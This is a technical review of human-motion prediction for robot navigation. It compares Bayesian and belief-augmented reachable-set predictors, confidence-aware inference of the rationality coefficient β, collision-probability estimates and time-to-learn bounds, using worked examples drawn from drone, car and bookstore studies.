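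In one of these walks, the person starts towards goal 2 and swings out towards goal 1 to get past the obstacle. The robot's belief in goal 1 rises sharply, and most of the Bayesian forecast moves to the wrong side of the room. The belief-augmented set contains the true path throughout.

In the two-goal example, suppose a person heading for goal 2 walks 20 degrees west of north to get round a large obstacle. That heading is 25 degrees off goal 1 and 65 degrees off goal 2, so each step multiplies the odds in favour of goal 1 by 2.4. After only five steps, or about 33 centimetres, the robot gives goal 1 a probability of 0.99 and goal 2 almost none, even though goal 2 was on its list of possible goals.

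But the belief-augmented predictor can still include the person's turn back towards goal 2, because a step straight at goal 2 stays above the threshold even at this belief. A heading more than about 30 degrees beyond the direction of goal 2 falls below the threshold, though, so someone who has to double back round the end of a long table may leave the set.

The Bayesian belief recovers quickly too. Once the person has cleared the obstacle, each step straight towards goal 2 multiplies the odds in favour of that goal by 7.4, and three steps, which take a third of a second, bring the belief in goal 1 below 0.2. The accuracy score falls for longer than the belief is wrong, because it counts every forecast whose two-second span includes an unexpected part of the detour. Some of those forecasts are made before the person begins to turn, when no observation could have revealed the obstacle. The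 score therefore partly measures how well a predictor guards against surprises, which gives predictors with wider sets an advantage.

### A TurtleBot and a person between two goals

Bajcsy and colleagues describe the TurtleBot trial in more detail. A real person walked between the two listed goals, and the robot's destination was behind the person's starting point, so its direct route led towards them. The robot planned six seconds ahead and kept replanning as the motion-capture system supplied new positions. Its top speed was 0.6 metres per second, about the walking speed in the model, so the distance between them could shrink by 1.2 metres every second.

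The robot collided with the person when it used the Bayesian forecast, and it left the test area when it avoided the full reachable set. When it used the belief-augmented set, it changed course early and passed the person safely.

Ratner (2022), in *Robot Planning and Execution with Unreliable Models*, uses the same scenario to show that a planner can fail even when its model represents uncertainty. The Bayesian forecast was a probability distribution, but it did not prevent the failure because the person's actual route lay in the gap between the distribution's two lobes.

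The trial shows that the failure can happen on real hardware, with a real person and ordinary replanning. One hand-picked scenario can't show how often it happens, and the midway goal happens to suit the belief-augmented predictor. A destination behind the person would have been a harder test. Collisions are also an imperfect measure of bad forecasts, because many people would step aside for an approaching robot, and the same forecast error would then not cause a collision.

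### Would a looser ε have done as well?

The simulations compare one setting of each predictor. The belief-augmented set was about twice as large as the Bayesian one, so some of its extra accuracy must come from covering more floor. One could check this by lowering ε until the two sets are the same size and comparing their accuracy, or until they are equally accurate and comparing their size.

The number 0.02 means different things for the two predictors, so using it for both doesn't make them comparable. For the belief-augmented predictor it is a density per radian that applies to a single heading, while for the Bayesian predictor it is the share of probability left out of a set of positions. The 2019 comparison by Bansal and colleagues instead used a Bayesian set meant to capture 95 percent of the probability. Neither paper tries a range of values for ε on the same walks.

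Some value of ε would have matched the accuracy, because ε = 0 gives the full reachable set. Ratner uses a forecast 1.8 seconds ahead to show how drastically the set shrinks as soon as ε is above zero. The important factor is how far a designer would have to lower ε towards zero, which varies enormously with the kind of error.

Leaving slightly less probability out of the predicted set might have been enough to handle the obstacle. When the robot's belief in goal 1 is 0.99, goal 2 still holds about 1 percent of the predicted probability. A set that leaves out 2 percent can therefore miss goal 2 completely, but one that leaves out only 0.05 percent must include at least 95 percent of the probability that leads to goal 2. That set might still miss the detour itself, but it would cover most of the person's eventual route to the goal.

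Including the walker between the goals requires a far more extreme setting. For distant goals, an even belief and the 18-step forecast, a rough calculation suggests that the Bayesian set reaches the walker only when it leaves out around one part in a million of the probability. This allows 10 centimetres for the size of a grid cell or a body. The figure is around one in a thousand for 9 steps and one in a trillion for 36. Few designers would choose such numbers unless they already knew which error to expect.

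At that extreme setting, the Bayesian set fills a little under half of the full disc, whichever number of steps the designer uses. With the same distant goals and even belief, the belief-augmented set fills about 95 percent of the disc. So in this case, a loosened Bayesian predictor would cover the midway walker with a much smaller set.

The larger set also protects people who walk much further off the line to any goal. To cover them, the Bayesian set would also have to fill nearly the whole disc. So for a single forecast with distant goals, the two predictors may lie at different points on much the same curve. The published average of 45 percent shows that the simulated rooms were different from this one, probably because the goals were closer, and the comparison could come out differently there. But the calculation makes it hard to attribute the whole difference in accuracy to the method.

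A full trade-off curve for each predictor would settle this. Each predictor would run on the same walks at many thresholds, and a graph would plot its accuracy against the volume of its predicted set. Both curves end at the same point, where the predicted set is the full reachable set. If one curve stayed above the other until then, its predictor would be the better choice at any smaller volume. If the curves crossed, the choice would depend on how much space the robot had.

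There is reason to expect the two predictors' curves to cross when the error is small. If the intent model is right, the Bayesian set is at least as likely to contain the person at a given future moment as any other set of the same size, because it takes the most probable positions first. Scoring whole paths complicates this a little. The belief-augmented predictor can gain an advantage only as the model gets worse. Separate curves for the five optimality levels, the seven goals and the seven obstacles would show how large the error has to be before that happens.

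Two other Bayesian predictors would also be useful baselines. One would assume a wider spread, say 90 degrees, which is the simplest way to express less trust in the model. The other would add a third hypothesis, that the person walks at random. Both would enlarge the forecast around the unexpected routes without solving a Hamilton–Jacobi equation.

*Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) comes closer to the missing comparison. It predicts sets for cars in recorded traffic from Waymo, the self-driving car company, and reports both coverage and set size at each prediction step. Conformal prediction adjusts the size of a set using the predictor's errors on earlier data, so that the set contains the truth at a chosen rate. The calibrated sets stayed above the 95 percent coverage target but were larger than the uncalibrated ones.

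The same procedure could calibrate both predictors to equal accuracy on a common set of walks, so that their volumes could be compared directly. That accuracy would carry over to new people only if they resemble those in the calibration data. Calibrating on people who walk to listed goals would not guarantee either predictor's accuracy for someone heading elsewhere.

### Later tests of related predictors

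Later experiments applied the idea to cars, recorded pedestrians and small crowds. They bear on two of the doubts above, whether ruling out unlikely actions is safe enough and whether sets of this size are small enough to use, but they don't repeat the three simulations.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) gives an example where ruling out unlikely actions isn't safe enough. Its predictor is a neural network that uses the road layout and recent movements to forecast a bell curve over another driver's steering and acceleration. The method keeps only the central part of each curve and calculates every position the other car could reach with those actions. This resembles the belief-augmented predictor, but it has no list of goals and its belief does not change along each predicted path.

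In their example, the other driver makes a U-turn at an intersection. The network's range of plausible actions doesn't include the U-turn, so the reachable set leaves it out, and the robot car recognises the manoeuvre too late and crashes. Another version widens the range when the network has been predicting badly. It detects the danger two seconds earlier, and the car stops before the line. A reachable set is therefore no safer than the rule that decides which actions go into it, and a fixed rule can fail even when the model is much more capable than a bell curve around two goals.

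Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) replace the list of goals with a list of behaviours for real pedestrians in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*. They cut recorded walks into short pieces and label each with the behaviour it shows. To predict a new pedestrian's movement, they select the pieces with the same label that began in about the same place and direction, then calculate a reachable set from the range of velocities in those pieces.

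On open data of real pedestrians, the sets for particular behaviours were less conservative than sets computed without the labels. Söderlund and colleagues prove that a set contains every position the pedestrian can reach, but the proof assumes that the system has identified the behaviour correctly and that the selected recordings include the full range of velocities. The guarantee therefore does not cover a wrong label, which is the counterpart of an unmodelled goal. The advantage of using recordings is that the velocities come from real people and need not follow a bell curve.

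In the trials by Lu and colleagues, a robot patrolled a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres while up to five people walked between random goals. The planner heavily penalised positions where the chance of a collision was 10 percent or more, a far more permissive limit than any of the thresholds above. Even so, the robot became too cautious around several people because the forecasts took up most of the free floor.

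Lu and colleagues narrowed the forecasts by ruling out high speeds for anyone the camera detected as standing still. This gives the robot more room to move but adds another assumption about what people will do next. The team still saw near-misses, which they attributed to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and people's behaviour.

Their method would also make unlikely routes difficult to recover by lowering ε. To run fast enough for several people, it represents each forecast with 8,192 simulated walkers. Usually none of them would take a route with a probability of one in a million, so no threshold could bring it back, although the method blurs the results slightly to fill small gaps. The people in these trials also often changed their paths in response to the robot, unlike the 49 simulated walkers.

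## Lowering confidence when a walker avoids a spill or heads for an unknown goal

The predictors compared so far use the same intent model at every step, even after it has predicted badly. If a robot expects a person to walk straight to the only door it models as a goal, and the person turns aside five times in a row, the sixth forecast is as narrow as the first. In 2018, Fisac and colleagues proposed that a robot should use these errors to decide how much to trust its next forecast.

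Fisac and colleagues' method infers the rationality coefficient β while the person walks. When the person stops moving as the model expects, the inferred β falls and the forecast spreads out. The person may still be acting sensibly, as when they duck away from a bee that has flown into the room, an example the researchers give of behaviour that no listed goal explains. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) say the aim is forecasts that "degrade gracefully" when someone moves unexpectedly, in the journal version of the work, *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*.

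### Inferring β from each step

The robot keeps a probability for each of several values of β and revises them after every observed step:

b′(β) = P(u | x; β, g) · b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β̂, g) · b(β̂)

This is the rule that updates the belief about goals, with values of β in place of goals. The sum runs over every value β̂ that the robot considers.

Suppose the goal is 5 metres away and the person can take a 1-metre step in any of four directions. The robot considers only the two values that Fisac and colleagues used as baselines, 0.05 and 10, and starts with even odds between them. Their score for walking, Q, gives these probabilities:

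| Step | Q | Probability if β = 0.05 | Probability if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −5 | 0.263 | 0.99997 |
| To the left (the right is the same) | −6.1 | 0.249 | 0.000017 |
| Directly away | −7 | 0.238 | 0.000000002 |

If the person steps straight towards the goal, the probability of the high value becomes 0.99997 / (0.99997 + 0.263), or about 0.79. If the person steps sideways, that probability becomes 0.000017 / (0.000017 + 0.249), or about 0.00007.

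Confidence falls much faster than it rises. At β = 0.05 the person chooses almost at random, so each step has a probability of about a quarter. A direct step is therefore at most about four times as likely under the high β as under the low one, but a sideways step is almost 15,000 times less likely. After two direct steps the high β has a probability of 0.94, and a single sideways step then cuts it to below 0.001.

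Using only two values of β makes the change very abrupt. Fisac and colleagues used about ten, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and found that this was enough to improve on a fixed β. Lu and colleagues used five in their trials. If the ten values run from 0.05 to 10, a sideways first step leaves 90 percent of the probability on the six values below 1. The robot then predicts a 39 percent chance that the next step goes straight to the goal. With only the two extreme values, that chance would be 26 percent, hardly more than for any other direction.

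The robot forecasts the person's future positions separately for each β, then averages the forecasts, weighted by its belief in each β. If it considers β = 0.05 and β = 10 equally likely, half the probability lies in a narrow strip leading to the goal and half in a cloud around the person. Each predicted path keeps one value of β throughout, whereas the belief-augmented predictor updates its belief along each path.

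### Forgetting old steps

A person becomes predictable again soon after stepping round a puddle, but the robot's confidence recovers slowly under the update as written. In the two-value example, the person takes five direct steps after the sideways one and ends up within 10 centimetres of the goal, but the robot still gives the high value a probability of only 0.05.

Fisac and colleagues therefore assume that β can change over time. Between observations, the robot moves its belief a little way back towards where it started:

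b(β) ← (1 − λ) · b(β) + λ · b₀(β)

Here b₀ is the starting belief and λ is the share of the belief that the robot resets at each step. With λ = 0.1, three direct steps after the sideways step bring the high value back to 0.78.

Forgetting also keeps the robot's forecasts from becoming too certain. At λ = 0.1 and even starting odds, the probability of the low value is at least 0.05 after each reset, however directly the person has been walking. A forecast made then gives a step to the left at least a 1.2 percent chance. Without forgetting, that chance would shrink towards 0.002 percent. Lowering λ to get steadier forecasts also lowers this minimum.

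Lu and colleagues added a more abrupt kind of forgetting. They reset the whole belief about goals and β to a uniform distribution whenever a person left a goal, because the walk just completed gives little information about the next one.

The same update works with other intent models. Nakamura and Bansal used it for the neural network that failed to foresee a driver's U-turn. Their method divides the variance of the network's bell curve over the driver's actions by β. It keeps a belief over two values of β, a low one and 1, where 1 leaves the network's prediction unchanged. Nakamura and Bansal average the two values and make one forecast from the result, whereas Fisac and colleagues average the forecasts.

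### Goals and confidence together

When the robot does not know the person's goal, it can keep one probability for each pair of a goal and a value of β:

b′(β, g) = P(u | x; β, g) · b(β, g) / Σ P(u | x; β̂, ĝ) · b(β̂, ĝ)

This partly fixes the weakness described at the start, that a belief about goals alone cannot show that every goal is wrong. Suppose one goal is 5 metres to the north, the other is 5 metres to the east, and the person steps south. With β fixed at 10, the step raises the belief in the eastern goal from 0.50 to 0.9999, because walking at right angles to a goal is less improbable than walking directly away from it.

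If the robot also considers β = 0.05 and starts with equal probabilities for all four pairs of goal and β, the same step leaves the eastern goal with a probability of 0.51. Nearly all the probability moves to the low value of β, so the robot treats its model as a poor explanation of the step and keeps both goals open.

The number of pairs is the number of goals times the number of β values, which is manageable for a short list of goals but less practical for quantities that vary continuously. Fisac and colleagues suggest estimating those quantities separately and running the β update on the current estimate. Their drone estimated walking speed this way, using a running average of recent measurements. Where constant re-estimation would be too slow, they suggest that the robot could re-estimate the rest of the model only when β falls, which indicates low confidence.

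### The 1 percent limit on collisions

The planner treats the forecast as a moving obstacle. For each point on a candidate path, it adds up the probability that the person will be close enough to collide at that moment, and it rejects the point if the total is above 1 percent. In the experiments, a collision meant the drone came inside a 30-centimetre square centred on the person, at any height. The planner enlarges this square to allow for the drone's largest possible drift from its planned path, which a method called FaSTrack calculates in advance.

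The limit is supposed to apply to the whole path, but the chance of a collision during a flight is hard to calculate from the chances at each moment. The simplest approach treats the moments as independent. If the chance is 1 percent at each of 20 moments, the total is 18 percent. If the planner checks the same flight at 200 moments, with the chance still 1 percent at each, the total rises to 87 percent, even though the drone and the person follow the same paths as before.

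Paiola, Grioli and Bicchi (2023), in *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path*, point out that under this assumption the estimate tends to 1 as the time steps shrink, so nearly every path looks certain to end in a collision. They consider the assumption reasonable for hazards that change much faster than the robot moves, such as falling debris. A pillar whose position is uncertain but fixed is the opposite extreme. Its position is sampled only once, so the risk is the probability that the pillar stands in the area the robot sweeps. A walking person falls somewhere between these extremes.

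Fisac and colleagues use the largest single-moment probability as their estimate for the whole path:

P(collision at any time) ≈ max over τ of P(collision at time τ)

The true figure can't be lower than this maximum, because a flight is at least as risky as its riskiest moment, and it can't be higher than the sum over all moments. The maximum is exact if the same few possible walks cause the danger throughout, but too low if different walks cause it at different moments, which is common when the person moves fast. Someone walking at 1 metre per second crosses a 30-centimetre square in 0.3 seconds. If the drone hovers in front of them and the planner checks every half-second, each check mostly covers different possible walks. Four checks at just under 1 percent could then add up to nearly 4 percent, and the planner would still accept the path.

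Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, measured how inaccurate such shortcuts can be. They planned 100 paths for a simulated ground robot among fixed obstacles and estimated the true collision probability of each from 100,000 simulated runs. The largest single-moment probability underestimated the true value by 40 percentage points on average, and the sum over all moments overestimated it by 41. Many of the paths were very risky because the robot's own movements were uncertain and the planner had checked only that the intended path was clear. The results don't imply errors of 40 points for a drone that keeps each moment below 1 percent, but the formula is the same and errs in the same direction.

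A better estimate can be quick to compute. One of the bounds that Patil and Tanaka tested adds up the single-moment probabilities and subtracts the chance of a collision at both of two neighbouring moments. Its average error was 10 points, and it took 0.18 seconds to compute, compared with 47 seconds for the simulated runs. An even simpler method may work for forecasts of people. Lu and colleagues' version of the method, which runs on a graphics processor, already follows 8,192 simulated walkers through the whole forecast, but it then converts them into a separate map for each moment, which discards the connection between moments. If the planner instead counted the walkers who come too close at any time, it would estimate a 1 percent risk to within about 0.1 of a percentage point, assuming that the intent model is right.

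Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate tends to be too optimistic. They defend it by pointing out that the robot keeps replanning and can abandon a path when the danger becomes clearer. They also assume the worst possible drift at each moment, which makes the figures for each moment too high and offsets some of the error.

Replanning helps only if the drone still has time to get out of the way. The planner assumed the drone's top speed was 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of the person's. A drone directly in the person's path needs 0.6 seconds to move 15 centimetres aside, so it has to start when the person is at least 75 centimetres away. The 2018 paper describes a guarantee of collision-free paths with arbitrarily high probability. By 2020, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had qualified the guarantee with the words "to a good approximation".

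### Forty-eight recorded walks

To test the method on real walks, Fisac and colleagues recorded 16 people in each of three settings, 48 walks in all, with a motion-capture system that measured positions about 235 times a second. They replayed each recording while a simulated drone flew through the same space with β inferred online, fixed at 0.05 or fixed at 10, so they compared all three methods on the same walks.

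In the first setting, the person walked straight to one of the robot's known goals. The second setting added the unmapped coffee spill. In the third, the person walked a triangle, going to two known goals and then back to the starting point, which was not among the robot's known goals.

| Setting | Smallest distance from the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | Similar for all three methods | Similar for all three methods |
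| Unmodelled obstacle (spill) | Larger with inferred β than with either fixed value | Shorter with inferred β than with either fixed value |
| Unmodelled goal (return to start) | Similar for all three methods | Several seconds shorter with inferred β than with either fixed value |

In the first setting, where the model is right, inferring β has little downside. The robot begins unsure, but the person's direct walk soon raises its confidence. At the spill, inferring β kept the drone at a safe distance in almost every walk. With β fixed at 10, the forecast still predicted a straight walk while the person curved around the coffee, and the drone came dangerously close.

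Surprisingly, keeping confidence permanently low did not fix the problem. At the spill, the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to the person and took longer than the drone with inferred β. In the first setting, Fisac and colleagues had expected low confidence to slow the drone down, but it did not.

Sixteen walks per setting can show a typical difference but are too few to test the 1 percent limit. Even if none of the 16 had ended in a collision, the true rate could be as high as 17 percent at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 walks without a collision.

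The two fixed values of β are also extreme. Fixing β at 1 would give the direct step in the four-direction example a probability of 0.56 and each sideways step 0.18. That predictor would have been harder to beat, and without it we can't tell how much of the gain comes from adapting β and how much from avoiding two badly chosen fixed values.

### Why low confidence was not safer

A low β predicts that the person will wander, so it can make a planner underestimate the chance that they will walk straight to the goal. In the four-direction example with β = 0.05, the chance of four direct steps in a row is 0.263⁴, or about 0.5 percent. A planner with a 1 percent limit would therefore let the drone occupy the spot 4 metres ahead of the person's current position just when someone walking straight to the goal would reach it. Shorter steps make the problem worse, because more of them have to go the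 same way. Once the person is three steps away, the chance rises to 1.8 percent and the planner rejects the spot. Replanning therefore often corrects the mistake, but late and perhaps with a sharp turn. Fisac and colleagues do not give this explanation for their result, but it fits both the closer approach at the spill and the lack of delay in the first setting.

The 1 percent limit on collision probability makes things worse, because the forecast's probabilities add up to 100 percent and so can't exceed 1 percent everywhere. For a collision square of 0.09 square metres, the positions that the planner rejects at any one moment can cover at most 0.09 / 0.01, or 9 square metres, whatever the value of β. The allowance for drift raises this figure somewhat. After 1.7 seconds, a person walking at 1 metre per second could be anywhere in an area of more than 9 square metres. From then on, spreading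 the forecast more widely leaves the drone free to enter some of the positions the person could reach, and a wide enough spread leaves it free to enter all of them.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compare the method with the full reachable set, the disc of everywhere the person could get to. With β = 10, almost all the probability falls on a few positions on the way to the goal. With β = 0.05, the positions above 1 percent fill a much larger part of the disc. When the person turned aside to avoid the spill, the set predicted with the inferred β grew but still extended towards the known goal. This was useful because the person was still going there, and the forecast with β fixed at 0.05 did not show that direction.

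In all three cases, forecasts further ahead covered a smaller share of the disc. This suggests choosing the limit and the replanning interval together, so that the robot replans before the person can get far outside the positions that a low-confidence forecast covers. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues (2018), in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance*, replanned every 50 to 300 milliseconds. At 1 metre per second, a person moves at most 30 centimetres in that time, so the disc is at most 0.28 square metres, which a forecast can easily cover. The comparison can help in choosing settings, but covering the disc does not prove that the drone will still have a safe path when it next replans.

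### One number for every kind of error

The fall in β shows that the model is predicting the walker's movement poorly, but not why. Someone passing a spill on the left will probably turn back to the right, towards the same goal, while someone heading for an unlisted door will keep going. The low-β forecast doesn't distinguish between them, and it gives each nearly the same chance of turning round as of carrying on.

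Lowering confidence works better for the spill than for the door, because the error at the spill ends once the person has passed it, while the error on a walk to an unlisted door continues at every step. An onlooker who had seen five steps west would expect a sixth, but the robot, with β near 0.05, gives another step west a probability of about a quarter. It gives four more steps west a probability of 0.4 percent, again below the planner's limit. The method detects that the listed goals are wrong but does not learn the direction in which the person is plainly walking. In the third setting of the experiment, inferring β saved time but did not increase the distance from the person, which is roughly what one would expect if it helps the robot only on the two walks to known goals.

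Lowering confidence can also compensate for modelling errors that have nothing to do with goals or obstacles. Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues flew two drones around two people, using a model in which each person ignored the other. When the people had to step round each other, confidence in both forecasts fell, so the drones gave them more room. This let the designers leave the interaction out of the model. In a larger simulation, five robots reached their goals among ten pedestrians who were also avoiding one another and the robots.

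A low-confidence forecast is more useful when physics restricts the person's movements. In one simulated example, a car drives straight down its lane and then swerves left to avoid a pothole that the predictor doesn't know about. The forecast widens near the pothole and narrows again once the car is back on course. In another, the car turns onto an unmapped access road, away from the only known goal, and confidence falls as soon as the turn begins. The car can steer but can't stop or turn on the spot, so even random steering carries it forwards. A low β therefore spreads the predicted paths out ahead of the car, whereas the forecast for a pedestrian who can step in any direction would stay centred near their current position. The cars followed paths fixed in advance, so the examples illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it would prevent a crash.

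### People who would have reacted

The drone was added after the 48 recordings were made, so the people in them could not respond to it. Fisac and colleagues assume that people do not react to the robot, which they consider realistic for small drones that are meant to stay out of the way. They add that the robot may benefit if people do avoid it, but its planning does not rely on this.

People do react to larger robots. In *How do walkers avoid a mobile robot crossing their way?*, Vassallo, Olivier and colleagues (2016) had seven people walk across a gymnasium while a robot 1.42 metres tall crossed their path at 1.4 metres per second without changing course. In 29 percent of 243 crossings, the person was on course to pass first but slowed or turned to let the robot go ahead. Nobody who was on course to pass second went first instead. *Walking with Robots* (2026) also describes bystanders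 in public places repeatedly clearing space for robots and adapting to their movement.

Such people would probably have kept farther from the drone in all three conditions, which could have hidden the advantage of inferring β. They would also have made the forecasts worse. A person who gives way leaves the direct route, so β falls and the robot swings wider or waits, and the person then has to respond to that. Vassallo and colleagues warn that when a walker and a robot both adjust, their adjustments can cancel out. Replayed walks can't show whether people and a robot that infers β would come to cross smoothly or keep disturbing each other.

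### The first step aside

The robot lowers its confidence only after the person has begun to deviate. Until then, every direct step towards the spill raises its confidence and narrows the forecast, so confidence is highest just before the person turns. In the two-value example without forgetting, two direct steps raise the probability of the high value to 0.94 and reduce the chance of a step to the left to 1.6 percent. After a third direct step, that chance is less than 0.5 percent, and a planner with a 1 percent limit would let the drone wait where the person is about to step. Forgetting with λ = 0.1 would keep the chance above the limit, but only by preventing the robot from ever becoming fully confident in its model, even for people who always walk straight to the goal.

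## How long a predictor takes to notice that its model is wrong

A robot that lowers its confidence after bad forecasts keeps planning with a poor forecast until it has seen enough evidence. The delay depends on the learning rule, the starting belief and how the person moves. Bansal and colleagues (2019) showed how to compute the shortest and longest delay in advance. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other learning rules and named the delay the time-to-learn.

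### Treating the belief as something the person steers

A walker's headings change a robot's belief much as a driver's steering changes a car's position. The analysis therefore uses the same joint state of position and belief as the belief-augmented reachable set, but computes how soon the person's actions could bring the belief to a target. The target might be a probability of at least 0.9 for the true hypothesis, regardless of where the person is at that point.

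The computation works backwards from the target. A state needs one observation if some permitted action leads from it into the target. It needs two if some permitted action leads to a state that needs one, and so on:

V_t(z) = min{ l(z), min over u of V_(t+Δt)(f(z, u)) }, with V_T(z) = l(z)

Here z is the joint state, and l(z) is zero or negative inside the target. The function f applies one step of walking and one update of the belief, Δt is the time between observations, and T is the end of the period under study. The formula gives the shortest time, which occurs when the person's movements help the robot as much as possible. Changing the inner minimum to a maximum gives the longest time, which occurs when they help as little as possible.

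The longest detection time is only useful if the person's actions are limited, since someone free to take any action could match the wrong hypothesis's predictions forever. Both papers allow only actions whose probability under the true intent is at least a threshold δ.

### Two observations or seven

In the 2019 example, the robot assumes that the person either walks straight ahead, with a spread of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or moves in random directions. It initially assigns 90 percent probability to random movement, but the person walks straight. Bansal and colleagues found that the robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign 90 percent probability to walking straight.

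The predictor detects its error soonest when the person walks exactly straight. That heading has a probability density of 3.99 per radian under straight walking and 0.159 under random movement, so each observation multiplies the odds of straight walking by 25. Raising the odds from 1:9 to 9:1 requires a factor of 81, so two observations are enough.

The robot takes longest to learn the truth when the person holds the least informative heading that still passes the threshold, 0.3 in this example. The paper gives that heading as 15 degrees, but with the stated spread the threshold falls at 13 degrees. At 15 degrees the density under straight walking is only 0.13, lower than under random movement, so the robot's belief would shift toward random movement and it would never learn the truth. At 13 degrees each observation multiplies the odds of straight walking by about 1.9, and the robot needs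 seven observations.

Seven to two is the same ratio as 11.2 to 3.2. (The continuous belief update in the paper would give a ratio nearer 3, so the exact match may be luck.)

In the slow case, someone who walks at 0.6 metres per second and keeps to the 13-degree heading for 11.2 seconds ends up 1.5 metres to one side of the straight line. At that moment, the robot's estimated probability that they are following the line reaches 90 percent. The model does not account for every deviation being to the same side.

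The 11.2-second bound depends heavily on the threshold δ. Lowering δ to 0.2 raises the number of observations from seven to twenty. Below 0.159, the person can choose headings that fit random movement better than straight walking, and the longest time becomes infinite. The bound therefore covers only people who never stray more than 13 degrees, and even under the model, about 2 percent of a straight walker's steps stray further than that.

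The opposite mistake usually shows up sooner. If the robot starts 90 percent sure of straight walking, a single step more than 22 degrees off the line makes it 90 percent sure of random movement. About 88 percent of a random walker's steps are that far off.

### The longest time over all hypotheses

Bansal and colleagues also define an overall longest time, for a robot that doesn't know which of two hypotheses is true:

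T_max = min{T¹_max, T²_max}

They advise the robot to guard against both possibilities until T_max, when it should know which is true. Setting T_max to the smaller of the two times can't guarantee that. Suppose the robot needs at most 4 seconds to recognise someone heading for goal 1 and at most 10 to recognise someone heading for goal 2. After 4 seconds it may still be undecided about a person going to goal 2, and it would stop guarding against both up to 6 seconds too early. The 2021 paper takes the larger value, so the printed minimum is almost certainly a slip.

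The 11.2-second figure is unaffected because it applies only to a person who walks straight. But the example has no useful overall maximum time. Every heading has a density of 0.159 under random movement, so at δ = 0.3 a random walker has no permitted actions. With δ below 0.159, a random walker may take any heading, including straight ahead, and one who kept going straight by chance would never give the robot reason to change its belief.

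### Committing too early at an intersection

Bajcsy and colleagues applied the larger value to a robot car turning left at a four-way intersection without signals, where an oncoming driver might go straight or turn left. The robot's planner guards against both manoeuvres up to a branching time, then follows one of two prepared plans, each of which guards against only one manoeuvre. This approach is safe only if the robot can tell the manoeuvres apart by the branching time.

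The simulations compared branching at the computed longest time, branching after a fixed 0.33 seconds and never branching. They varied the cars' starting speeds, the driver's manoeuvre and the robot's starting belief.

| Planner | Starting belief | Average distance left to the robot's goal | Average smallest gap between the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never branches | Not used | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
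| Branches after 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Branches after 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| Branches at the longest time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| Branches at the longest time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
| Branches at the longest time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

A negative gap means a collision. The robot observed the other car every 0.089 seconds, so 0.33 seconds contained only three full intervals. Three observations can raise belief in the correct manoeuvre from 50 to 90 percent only if they favour it by more than 2 to 1 on average. When the planner branched too early, the robot could reach a position from which no plan was safe against both manoeuvres.

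When the robot waited for the computed time, the average gap stayed above half a metre whatever the starting belief, and the robot still got closer to its goal than when it never branched. But the standard deviations of the gaps were about 0.8 metres, so the averages don't show that every run was safe. The fixed time was also just one poor choice, and comparing many branching times would show whether the computed time is longer than necessary.

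Contingency planning has since moved towards choosing the branching time during the drive. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reviews planners that set this time based on the current scene and the forecast's uncertainty, though the extra computation makes them hard to run in dense traffic.

### Two to six observations in a bookstore

The bookstore study measures how soon a robot could discover that its model doesn't fit the person at all. The robot's model includes one goal, the door, and two possible values of the rationality coefficient: β = 1, for a person who tends to move towards the door, and β = 0, for random movement. Bajcsy and colleagues computed the shortest time to reach 90 percent belief in β = 0 from 1,010 starting positions. They gave the two values equal probability at the start and set no limit on the person's actions.

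The answer ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds depending on position. With an observation every 0.45 seconds, that is two to six observations.

In the open space near the door, a person can walk directly away from it, which is strong evidence against the model. In a cramped corner, every route that avoids the shelves could also be the start of a walk to the door. The four-direction example from the previous section shows the difference. Two steps directly away from the goal raise an even belief in β = 0 to 92 percent, but a first sideways step raises it only to 57 percent. (The step lengths and rewards differ from those in the bookstore, so only the pattern carries over.)

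An optimistic starting belief slows detection. A robot that starts 90 percent sure its model is right needs the odds to change by a factor of 81 before it is 90 percent sure the model is wrong. A robot that starts at 50 percent needs a factor of only 9, which takes half as many equally informative observations.

The starting estimate matters for other learning rules too. In another bookstore test, the robot learned how much a person cared about avoiding obstacles, on a scale from 0 to 1, by adjusting its estimate a little after each observation. When the estimate started at 0.9, the robot needed at least 4.7 seconds to learn that the true value was 0.1. Shelves blocked the direct route, so even someone who cared mostly about the goal began by walking round them. When the estimate started at 0.25, the robot could learn any other value in under 2.2 seconds.

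A designer could speed up detection by setting the threshold below 90 percent belief, but this would cause more false alarms. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats a trajectory predictor's failure as a change to detect in its errors, and seeks the shortest delay for a given limit on false alarms. If the bookstore robot starts from even odds and watches someone who really follows its model, the chance that it ever becomes 90 percent sure the model is wrong is at most 1 in 9. Requiring 99 percent lowers that maximum to 1 in 99 but takes about twice as much evidence.

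### How far away the robot has to stay

At the study's walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, a person covers 0.55 metres during the 0.9-second delay and 1.6 metres during the 2.72-second delay. If a robot approaches them at the same speed, the gap shrinks by 1.1 to 3.3 metres before the robot assigns a 90 percent probability to its model being wrong. A planner that updates every 0.3 seconds can add another 0.36 metres, and braking adds more.

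A robot that relies on detecting the error therefore needs well over 3 metres of clearance in the worst parts of the shop. It needs less elsewhere, which is why Bajcsy and colleagues advise more caution around people in constrained spaces. They also warn that a robot can't react quickly enough if it waits longer than the shortest time-to-learn between replans. Even frequent replanning can't make up for missing evidence, and the shortest times assume that the person's movements are as revealing as possible, so detection will often take longer with real people.

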